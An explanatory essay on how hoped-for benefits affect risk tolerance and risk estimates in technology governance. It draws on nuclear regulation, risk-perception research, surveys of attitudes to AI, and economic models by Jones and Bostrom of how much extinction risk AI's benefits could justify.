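# How Large Anticipated Benefits Shape Risk Tolerance in Technology Governance

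## What separates a fair trade of risk for benefit from a distorted one?

Technology governance means deciding which dangerous technologies people may develop and use, and on what conditions. Most such decisions weigh a hoped-for benefit, such as a vaccine or cheap electricity, against a chance of serious harm. US officials did this twice in July 2026, with contrasting results. A United States Government (2026) policy barred federal funding for some research that makes pathogens more dangerous, on the ground that its potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule from the same month, would no longer require nuclear plants, hospitals and other licensees to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The commission, which licenses civilian reactors, proposed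 the change in response to a presidential order to reform its rules so that companies could build many more reactors.

One regulator may assess a danger accurately and accept it because the benefit is worth it. Another may want the benefit so much that they underestimate the danger. Either decision could be sound or mistaken, and both regulators sign the same permit, so an observer cannot tell from the permit alone whether the regulator underestimated the danger.

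### Terms and a worked example

Catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic, a major reactor accident or worse. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, a chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Risk tolerance is the highest chance of a particular harm that a person or institution will accept. For example, a town might accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a small chemical spill but refuse a far smaller chance of an explosion.

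The usual tool for comparing uncertain options is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, an experimental study of how people judge other people's decisions, used a medical case that shows the arithmetic well. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition and can expect to live to 65. A bypass operation would raise that to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. Counting only years of life, and taking 70 as the figure for patients who survive surgery, the man has 10 years to come without the operation. With it he has a 92% chance of 15 years and an 8% chance of none:

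0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 = 13.8 years.

The operation gives the patient 3.8 more expected years. The same calculation also gives a risk tolerance. If *p* is the chance of dying in surgery, the two options break even when (1 − *p*) × 15 = 10, which makes *p* one in three. A patient who cared only about expected years would accept any risk below that. The threshold would be one in eleven if the operation added only one year, and one in two if it added ten. In general, it is *b*/(10 + *b*), where *b* is the number of years the operation adds if the patient survives.

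Many people would refuse a one-in-three chance of dying next week in exchange for five more years in old age, and a simple expected-value calculation gives no reason to call them foolish. But the result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. By the same calculation, an operation that promised ninety extra years would justify a nine-in-ten chance of death. Whoever estimates the benefit therefore strongly influences how much danger looks acceptable.

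Benefit framing presents a decision about safety mainly in terms of the technology's expected benefits. For example, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) opens with dependence on foreign technology, regulatory barriers and support for domestic industry, and presents safety as a concern for the commission to balance against economic and national security gains. Such framing is a reason to examine the risk estimate more closely, because the people producing it know which answer would be welcome. It does not prove that anyone has made an error, as the benefits may be real and the figures correct.

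### Higher tolerance and lower estimates

A benefit can change a decision about safety by raising the risk that people knowingly accept or by lowering their estimate of the risk. In the surgical case, a patient who accepts a higher chance of death after learning that the operation adds ten years instead of five has made no mistake. But suppose a surgeon who is excited about a new technique quotes an 8% death rate when the hospital's own records indicate 40%. The patient agrees because 8% is below his threshold of one in three, so he has not consented to the risk he is actually taking. At a 40% death rate, his expected survival is 0.6 × 15, or 9 years, which is less than he had without surgery.

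Accepting more risk in exchange for greater benefits is defensible. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, challenged the idea of a "de minimis" risk, one so small that regulators can ignore it whatever its source, and argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits. It follows that a tiny risk can be too much if the activity offers no benefit, and that a larger one may be worth taking if the benefit is large enough, so regulators need to consider benefits to tell these cases apart.

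Lowering the estimate of a risk has no such defence, because a country's need for electricity does not make a reactor less likely to fail. Yet people's judgments behave a little as if it did. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether people judge a technology's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it, a habit called the affect heuristic. In the study, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short passage on each technology that covered only its risk or only its benefit, and rated everything again. The passage praising nuclear power's benefits, for instance, discussed oil imports and growing demand for electricity but not safety. In the 331 cases where a passage shifted the judgment it addressed in the intended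 direction, the other judgment moved the opposite way 45% of the time (perceived risk fell as perceived benefit rose, or the reverse), stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved in the same direction 23% of the time. This is a tendency, and students' broad ratings are some distance from an engineer's calculation of an accident rate, but the study does establish that information about benefits can change a risk judgment on which it has no obvious bearing.

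Policy documents often mix changes in risk tolerance with changes in risk estimates. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, President Trump told the commission to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which is an instruction about tolerance that a government may give. He also declared that the commission's model of radiation harm, which assumes that every dose adds to cancer risk in proportion to its size, lacks a sound scientific basis. This is a factual claim that only evidence about radiation can support. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the commission's proposal kept the model and justified removing ALARA largely by cost, so on paper the commission changed its tolerance for risk without changing its estimate.

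A distortion is a change in a safety judgment caused by a hoped-for benefit rather than by evidence about the danger or a stated trade-off. An agency that decides to accept more danger but announces that the technology has turned out to be safe also distorts the judgment, even if its private reasoning was clear. The public then cannot contest the trade-off, because officials have presented it as a finding.

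### Three checks

Nobody outside an agency or a laboratory can observe why its staff changed their minds. Observers can, however, put three questions to the record of a decision:

1. Did the risk estimate move for any reason other than evidence?
2. Did the decision-makers compare the benefit with what safer alternatives offered?
3. Did they disclose unfavourable evidence, and did they use it?

To answer the question about the estimate, one has to find out what changed between the older figure and the newer one. New data, a corrected error or a better model would be evidence, but a construction target or a licensing deadline would not. US agencies have tried to protect their estimates by separating the work of producing them from decisions about what to do. A history of risk assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mentions early guidance on pesticides and cancer that recommended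 analysing health data independently of the economic impact. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that the council's 1983 "Red Book", which shaped federal practice, recommended a conceptual distinction between risk assessment (how large is the danger?) and risk management (what should be done about it?). This is compatible with Fischhoff's argument, because benefits still belong in the decision, though not in the estimate.

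The line between a fair trade and a distorted one is never perfectly clear. At very low radiation doses, the data do not settle which model is right, so someone has to choose an assumption, and choosing a cautious one depends partly on which mistake they think would be worse. When an agency changes such an assumption, it helps to ask whether it would have made the same change for a technology that promised very little. If not, the change was driven by the promised benefit. Suspicious timing alone does not prove distortion. A revision that began with an order to promote a technology may still be correct, provided that the evidence for it would persuade someone who did not care about promoting the technology.

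Considering the alternatives can reverse a decision even when every risk figure is accurate. Suppose a drug with no risk of death would let the heart patient live to 69. The drug gives him 14 years and the operation gives him an average of 13.8, so surgery is now the worse choice, though still much better than doing nothing. A risky project should be judged by its additional benefit, meaning what it offers beyond the best safer alternative. Here, surgery offers a survivor only one more year than the drug, which lowers the tolerable death rate from one in three to one in fifteen, below the actual 8%.

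Advocates of a project seldom have a reason to list the options that would make it unnecessary, and analysts can miss them too. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite 1970s studies that compared coal with nuclear power as ways of meeting the country's demand for electricity but left out the option of slowing the growth in demand. Neglecting alternatives can also make a regulator too cautious. Trump's order was right to point out that substitutes for nuclear energy carry risks of their own, such as air pollution, because refusing a reactor may keep a coal plant running.

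The Red Book's recommendations again supply a standard for handling unfavourable evidence. Agencies should publish written risk assessments and submit them to review by outside scientists before making regulatory decisions, since officials can fit an assessment to a decision they have already made. Publication alone is not enough, because a worrying test result in an appendix has had no influence if the risk estimate, design and operating conditions all stay the same and nobody explains why. Unfavourable evidence also includes bad news about the benefit, such as a failed trial or a rising cost estimate, because an inflated benefit raises tolerance for risk, just as a hidden accident lowers the risk estimate.

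Concealment weakens the other checks as well. If a company withholds its accident data, outsiders cannot tell whether its risk estimate followed the evidence.

A trade can pass all three checks and still be unfair to some people. The heart patient takes the risk and gets the benefit himself, but people who live near a laboratory or a reactor may bear the risk while others get most of the benefit. Fischhoff held that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. A failed check also doesn't show that the decision was wrong. If the surgeon quotes a risk of 8% and the true risk is 20%, the operation still offers 12 expected years against 10, so the surgeon recommended the better option despite misjudging the danger.

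### Judging decisions by how they turn out

Whether a plant later runs safely or melts down does not settle whether the regulator was right to license it. Yet people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, as Baron and Hershey found in five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and some cases differed only in how they ended. The physician's choice of a heart operation received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information and faced the same 8% risk in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Students whom the researchers asked about this agreed that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

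Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet." Whether a bet was good depends on the stakes and the odds when someone placed it. A patient's death in an operation with an 8% death rate does not show that the rate was really higher, nor does a patient's survival show that a surgeon who never looked up the rate was careful.

Outcomes still provide some information. Baron and Hershey accept that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, is reasonable grounds for suspecting a bad decision when an observer knows nothing about what the decision-makers knew. The suspicion is better justified when the decision-makers have a motive to mislead whoever evaluates them. People can also use outcomes to correct their estimates of the odds for the next decision of the same kind, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals what is in it.

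Experience reveals the odds of rare disasters slowly. Suppose that experts disagree about whether a type of plant has a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Ten years without an accident would be 90% likely if the higher figure were true and 99% likely if the lower one were, so a decade without one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. An accident in those ten years would be nearly ten times as likely under the higher figure, and should change minds about whether to license the next plant. It would not show whether the officials who licensed the first one had weighed the evidence available to them honestly. People cannot learn the odds of existential disasters this way, because they can look back only on the gambles that humanity survived, and that record would contain no such disaster whatever the odds had been.

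## Do people accept more danger from technologies they expect to benefit from?

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident records to study how much danger people had put up with. He compared the deaths an activity caused with the money people earned from it or spent on it, and looked for a rule connecting the two. Such a rule would give a government some idea of how much danger the public would accept from a new technology, once it knew how large the benefit would be.

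Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do. It works only if society has already reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein attribute this assumption to Starr in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The method also requires preferences to stay stable enough for past choices to predict future ones.

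### Starr's cube law

Starr began with miners. Accident rates were higher where wages were higher, and they rose with roughly the third power, or cube, of the wage. He then estimated risks and benefits for activities that people choose, such as skiing, and for dangers they can hardly avoid, such as those of electric power, and saw a similar pattern in each group. If *R* is the accepted risk of death, *B* is the benefit and *k* is a constant, the rule is:

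*R* = *k* × *B*³

Doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight. If people accept one death a year per million users from a technology worth $100 a year to each user, they would accept eight deaths from one worth $200 and a thousand from one worth $1,000. Starr also concluded that, for the same benefit, the public would accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

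In an expected-value calculation, acceptable risk rises much more slowly with benefit than it does under Starr's cube law. Someone who puts a fixed money value on avoiding a given chance of death would accept twice the risk for twice the benefit. The heart patient in the earlier example would accept only one and a half times as much risk for ten extra years as for five. So if Starr's law were right, large benefits would have raised the public's tolerance for risk far more than this calculation justifies.

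Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's figures and could not reproduce his law. They worked in a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. They pointed out that only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, since workers in safe jobs earn a basic wage too. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average basic rate in soft-coal mining in 1967, risk rose almost linearly with the remaining pay. For voluntary activities, risk rose with roughly the 1.8 power of benefit. For involuntary ones the power was about six, but that fit used only three data points, because Starr had no benefit figure for the fourth, natural hazards, and had placed it on the chart arbitrarily. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by about two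 in the mining data, 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so no single ratio separated them.

Starr's benefit figures were just as fragile. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to about $100 per person. Neither figure is plainly wrong, but under a cubic rule a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk. If the voluntary and involuntary curves were both cubic and a thousandfold apart, valuing electricity at $100 would move it from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one.

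Even with better data, a death toll would not show that anyone had agreed to the risk. Accident statistics measure actual risk, but Otway and Cohen objected that people respond to the risk they perceive, often with poor information. A miner who never learned the accident rate did not knowingly accept that risk for higher pay. Wages also depend on things other than risk. Large coal mines, for example, generally paid better than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents.

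In a January 1970 *Washington Post* column, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had attacked Starr's use of past deaths. Starr had counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and compared nuclear plants against that figure. Lederberg replied that households can reduce their risk from ordinary electricity by paying for good wiring and taking care with appliances, but nobody can buy personal protection from a reactor accident. The death toll from conventional power might therefore reflect something like a fair bargain without showing what risk people would accept from nuclear power.

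Starr replied in a 1970 letter that Lederberg had misread him. He wrote that he had described a historical balance in an approximate and exploratory way, and had not advocated nuclear power or any standard of acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen observed that by 1975 some later, less careful authors seemed to regard the curves as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

### Surveys of acceptable risk

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. They gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies that ranged from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants rated only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. Participants gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scaled the rest from there, so an item twice as risky scored 20. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable,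 could acceptably be higher, or was too high, and if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable risk.

In half of the judgments, participants wanted more safety, and in only 10% would they have accepted more danger. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people were dissatisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced risks against benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's premise that society had found the optimum. But the survey gave some support to his claim about benefits. Acceptable risk correlated with perceived benefit at 0.42 among participants who had rated risks first and at 0.31 among those who had rated benefits first, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures suggests that benefit accounted for roughly 10% to 18% of the differences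 in acceptable risk between items.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 US residents recruited online, and did not find even this modest relationship (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Their participants ranked the 30 items much as the original participants had, with correlations between the two surveys of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. But the correlations between acceptable risk and benefit were −0.12 and −0.19, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Participants accepted present risks in 66% of judgments, compared with 40% in 1978.

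The two surveys don't settle the matter. With 30 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the lower of the 1978 figures was close to what chance could produce. The people in the first survey were also more alike, and its researchers described them as generally liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber add that many of the listed risks had fallen in the decades between the surveys, which may be why fewer people wanted further reductions.

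Neither survey asked for the most risk people would accept, and the 2013 scores for vaccinations and handguns show why this is a weakness. Vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, but participants wanted them to be somewhat safer, so their acceptable risk came out at about 12. Handguns scored only 26 for benefit and 77 for risk, but on average participants wanted almost no change, so their acceptable risk came out at about 70. Taken literally, these scores mean that people would tolerate about six times as much danger from handguns as from vaccinations. More likely, participants started from the present risk of each item and considered whether more safety would be worth the cost, as the instructions told them to. Someone who wants a safe vaccine to be even safer might accept a much riskier one in an epidemic if no other existed.

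Perceived benefit is not the only influence on how much risk people accept. Participants in both surveys rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how new it was and whether it could kill many people at once. The ratings fell into two broad groups, which psychologists call dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risks seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond people's control, while unknown risks are new, delayed or poorly understood. In 2013 these two factors explained about a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk, and adding perceived benefit did not explain any more of it. For example, participants considered nuclear power about as beneficial as fire fighting but wanted it to be about two and a half times safer, and they dreaded it more than anything else on the list. In the earlier studies that Slovic and colleagues review, dread was also the most important predictor of how strictly the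 public wanted a hazard to be regulated.

### When a benefit changes the perceived danger

People who support a beneficial technology may be accepting its danger, or they may not see much danger. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found evidence for the second explanation. The riskier people judged an activity to be, the less beneficial they tended to judge it. This pattern held on two different measures and depended on people's overall evaluation of the activity. Those who liked a technology tended to think it both useful and safe.

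This result may arise simply because people who are asked how risky something is subtract its benefits and report the net danger. Finucane and colleagues designed the first of their two experiments to rule this out. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave 28 of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Subtraction takes thought, so if it causes the inverse relationship between the two ratings, time pressure should weaken that relationship. Time pressure should strengthen it if the cause is a general feeling of liking or dislike, which comes quickly.

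The relationship became stronger under time pressure. For a typical item, the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with pressure and close to zero without. The difference was smaller when correlations were calculated across items for each student. These averaged −0.45 with pressure and −0.33 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Still, deliberate subtraction does not explain why time pressure would strengthen the relationship.

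Their second experiment, in which students read passages about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, provided evidence about cause. A passage arguing that nuclear power was safe lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not discuss benefits. Their finding that risk and benefit ratings moved in opposite directions 45% of the time covers only cases where the passage had first worked as intended. Across all 657 cases, the rating for the quality the passage did not mention moved in the predicted direction 34% of the time, moved the wrong way 22% of the time and did not change in the rest.

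Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the same passages but a better statistical method that accounted for the size of every change. Passages that emphasised benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points out of ten on average. Passages that emphasised risks lowered perceived benefit by about one point, and passages that reassured readers about risk raised it by 0.74.

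Contrary to the prediction, people who read passages that played down the benefits did not judge the technologies more dangerous. They did judge them less beneficial, but their average risk rating fell by 0.14 points. If people react the same way outside the laboratory, exaggerating a technology's benefits could make it look safer, and later disappointment would not bring people back to their original estimate of the risk.

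Efendic and colleagues point out that neither team's experiments established that emotion connects the changes they measured in people's judgments, and that some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Someone who answers that way may not have changed their mind about the chance of an accident.

### Are beneficial technologies really safer?

Finucane and colleagues argue that the useful technologies in a society will tend to be more dangerous than the useless ones, because societies tend to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. A society might start with four technologies: one useful and safe, one useful and dangerous, one useless and safe, and one useless and dangerous. If it bans the last, one of the two remaining useful technologies is dangerous, while the remaining useless one is safe. Learning that a surviving technology is useful should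 therefore make an observer more worried about its danger, since its usefulness may be the only reason society tolerates it.

Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may have some sense of the real relationship between risk and benefit, which could explain why some of the passages failed. A reader who learns that a technology offers little benefit may like it less and so judge it riskier, but may also suppose that nobody would keep using it if it were dangerous, and so judge it safer.

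A better argument for the innocent explanation is that countries work harder to make valued technologies safe. In commercial aviation, for example, accidents and deaths have declined since the 1970s while passenger numbers have grown. Such efforts could make some useful technologies safer than useless ones. But if this were a strong general pattern, the participants who rated risks in the 2013 survey should have given low scores to the items that other participants rated as beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship between the two groups' average ratings.

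Real differences between technologies also can't easily explain the experiments with passages, because people rated the same technology before and after reading. Reading about the benefits of nuclear power gives someone little reason to revise their estimate of its risks, though they might guess that governments supervise an important industry more carefully.

### AI experts and the public

People judging AI also seem to give benefits more weight than risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom lived in Germany. Each participant considered 15 of 71 scenarios, chosen at random, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated each scenario's likelihood within ten years, its risk to them personally, its usefulness,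 and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

The experts were more optimistic than the public. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the scenarios an average of 19 for risk and 15 for benefit, while the public gave 35 for risk and −5 for benefit. The researchers estimated how strongly each judgment predicted the overall rating. Perceived benefit had about twice the weight of perceived risk among the public and about three times the weight among the experts, largely because risk counted for less with the experts. An expert and a member of the public who agreed completely about a scenario's dangers could therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it.

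Risk and benefit ratings were again negatively correlated, at −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. The weaker correlation among experts may mean that they are better at judging risk and benefit separately. But the correlation is not necessarily all error, since some of it could come from the scenarios themselves. A participant who happened to draw several threatening ones would tend to report high risk and low benefit.

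Rating a scenario positively in the survey does not mean consenting to a particular chance of catastrophe, and regulators have to consider more than personal risk. The experts came from the researchers' networks, lists of recent authors and conference speakers, and colleagues' recommendations, so they may not represent the field. The results also do not show which group judged the danger more accurately.

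### From survey respondents to regulators

None of these studies tested safety regulators at work, and laypeople judge risk differently from experts. Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople can estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but that their ratings of "risk" also reflect concerns such as catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. Experts' ratings follow technical estimates of yearly deaths much more closely. A 0.62-point fall in the public's perceived risk therefore can't be converted into a percentage error in an official estimate.

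Unlike the participants, regulators can also consult accident data, use explicit models and ask outsiders to check their work, and they usually have months to decide. The Australian experiment suggests that time may help, since the relationship between risk and benefit was weak when students could answer at their own pace.

These protections are least effective for the risks that matter most here. A new type of reactor or an engineered virus has little or no accident record, so specialists must rely partly on judgment to decide which failures to consider and how likely they are. Slovic and colleagues left open whether experts who go beyond hard evidence run into the same difficulties as laypeople. Brauner's AI experts showed the inverse pattern to some extent, though they were rating broad scenarios rather than calculating probabilities.

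Starr's question about tolerance is easier to apply to officials' decisions than the findings about perception, because officials can state openly that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. But they can't determine from public attitudes how much larger the risk should be. The power law depended on a few unstable data points, and later surveys gave conflicting results on whether acceptable risk rises with benefit at all. The experiments provide firmer evidence that praise for a technology can lower its perceived risk, so there is good reason to apply the first of the three checks whenever an official risk estimate falls as enthusiasm rises.

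## How much extinction risk could faster growth or longer lives justify?

Officials could try to calculate how much extra danger a larger benefit justifies instead of relying on public attitudes. Economists and philosophers have done this most explicitly for advanced AI, because its supporters expect very fast growth and cures for most diseases, while many researchers fear that it could cause human extinction. Their calculations justify anything from no risk to any risk short of certain extinction, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of extra wealth and extra years of life, and about whose interests count. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is explains little of the range.

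### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford University economist Jones (2023) asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In the model, running the AI raises consumption per person at a yearly rate *g* and carries a yearly extinction risk *δ*. Switching it off ends both the growth and the risk, and survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumed that society chooses the running time in advance and receives all the growth and risk at once.

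Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare, or utility, that a person gets each year from consuming an amount *c*, with death counting as zero. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* × *c*. Multiplying that by *u*′(*c*), the welfare from one more unit of consumption, gives the gain. The expected loss is *δ* × *u*(*c*), because extinction would take away all of a person's welfare. Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when:

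*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and the right side is growth divided by annual extinction risk. Population size does not matter, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which a planner reduces the weight of future welfare, does not matter either.

Jones based the value of a year of life on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about that size. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 per remaining year, about six times the $40,000 Jones used for average yearly consumption.

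Suppose that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life, now worth six years of consumption, is worth ten. How long that takes depends on diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of extra consumption to add less welfare as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption is 1, utility is 6 + ln *c*, and so is the value of a year of life. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

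If the annual risk is 2% instead, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but he pointed out that the real uncertainty about AI surely covers both 1% and 2%.

The result is just as sensitive to the value of life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts average American consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of six. With logarithmic utility and a 2% annual risk, society would then run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

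### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so people can always become much better off by becoming much richer. Economists often use functions in which utility approaches a maximum instead. One of these, scaled to match the same value of life today, is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. It gives a person 6 units of welfare at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that and 6.75 at four times that, and it stays below 7 however rich they become.

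With this function, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer than today. At a 1% annual risk, society would therefore run the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40 and accept a 4% chance of extinction instead of 33%. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for this function. If *γ* is 3, society would stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2% chance of extinction.

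Rich and poor people would also choose differently. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. That person would want to run the AI even at a 2% annual risk, which the average American would not accept.

In Jones's second model, society no longer chooses how long to run the AI. It either adopts the AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction, or never uses it. Without the AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths raise the total discount rate to 2%.

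When *γ* is 2, welfare falls short of its maximum of 7 by 1/*c*, a gap that shrinks as people get richer. Discounted at 2%, a permanent stream of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. At 2% growth, the gap reduces this by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. At 10% growth, the gap reduces it by only about 8, to 342. Society should therefore accept the AI if its chance of success multiplied by 342 is at least 325, which allows an extinction risk of up to 4.9%.

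Suppose the AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, which economists call a singularity. The shortfall disappears, welfare rises from 342 to 350, and the acceptable risk rises only to 7.1%. Ordinary growth would already have provided much of the welfare that extra wealth can bring. If consumption did not grow without the AI, the same calculation would justify a risk of one in seven.

Jones calculated these cutoffs for several versions of the promised benefit:

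| How fast the benefits of wealth diminish | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing and noted that much of economics uses values of *γ* above 1. But a value that describes how people handle money may not describe how humanity should treat extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that models of this kind use one number for both people's willingness to shift consumption between years and humanity's willingness to risk its existence.

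### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk much more than infinite wealth does. In Jones's example, annual mortality falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When *γ* is 2 and growth is 10%, this raises welfare after a successful launch from 342 to 458 and the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Each extra year of life adds another year of welfare, while extra wealth only brings people who already live well slightly closer to maximum welfare. A forecast that AI will cure diseases can therefore justify far more danger than a forecast that it will make people rich, so anyone who defends a large risk by predicting cures needs good evidence for them. 10% growth alone would not justify a 20% chance of extinction at either of the higher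 values of *γ* in the table.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examined much greater gains in lifespan. He is known for arguing that reducing existential risk should be a priority for the sake of future generations, but here he took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever society chooses. He asked when such people would benefit from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

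An average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine developed by superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. The calculation is the same as the heart patient's in the first section, but the potential benefit is far larger. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

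Critics of AI companies have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Refusing surgery does not make the patient safe, and a careful patient might accept a high risk or wait for a better surgeon.

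### The cost of delay

The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom also considered launching it later, after researchers have made it safer. Waiting has a cost in his model, because one in 40 people dies each year before they can benefit. Let *m*₀ be this death rate, *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula gives the risk at which society should stop waiting:

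(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, society should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points of extinction risk, while 2.5% of people die from other causes. After about nine years, another year of waiting removes only about two points, too little to justify the deaths. The wait is about 14 years if the risk starts at 80%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

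Faster safety research lowers the acceptable risk. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, society should wait until the risk falls to about 3%, but if it removes only 1% of it each year, society should launch at any risk below 69%. Because society can wait, someone who accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions about longevity and expected 10% safety progress a year should still oppose launching at a 50% risk, even though that is far below the 97% threshold.

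A 3% yearly discount rate also lowers the break-even risk for launching now or never from 97% to 44%, because 40 expected years of life then count as about 18 and 1,400 count as about 33. Discounting explains much of the gap between Bostrom's headline figure and Jones's cutoffs, which include it from the start. If Jones had simply compared 100 years of life with 200, his cutoff would have been 50%.

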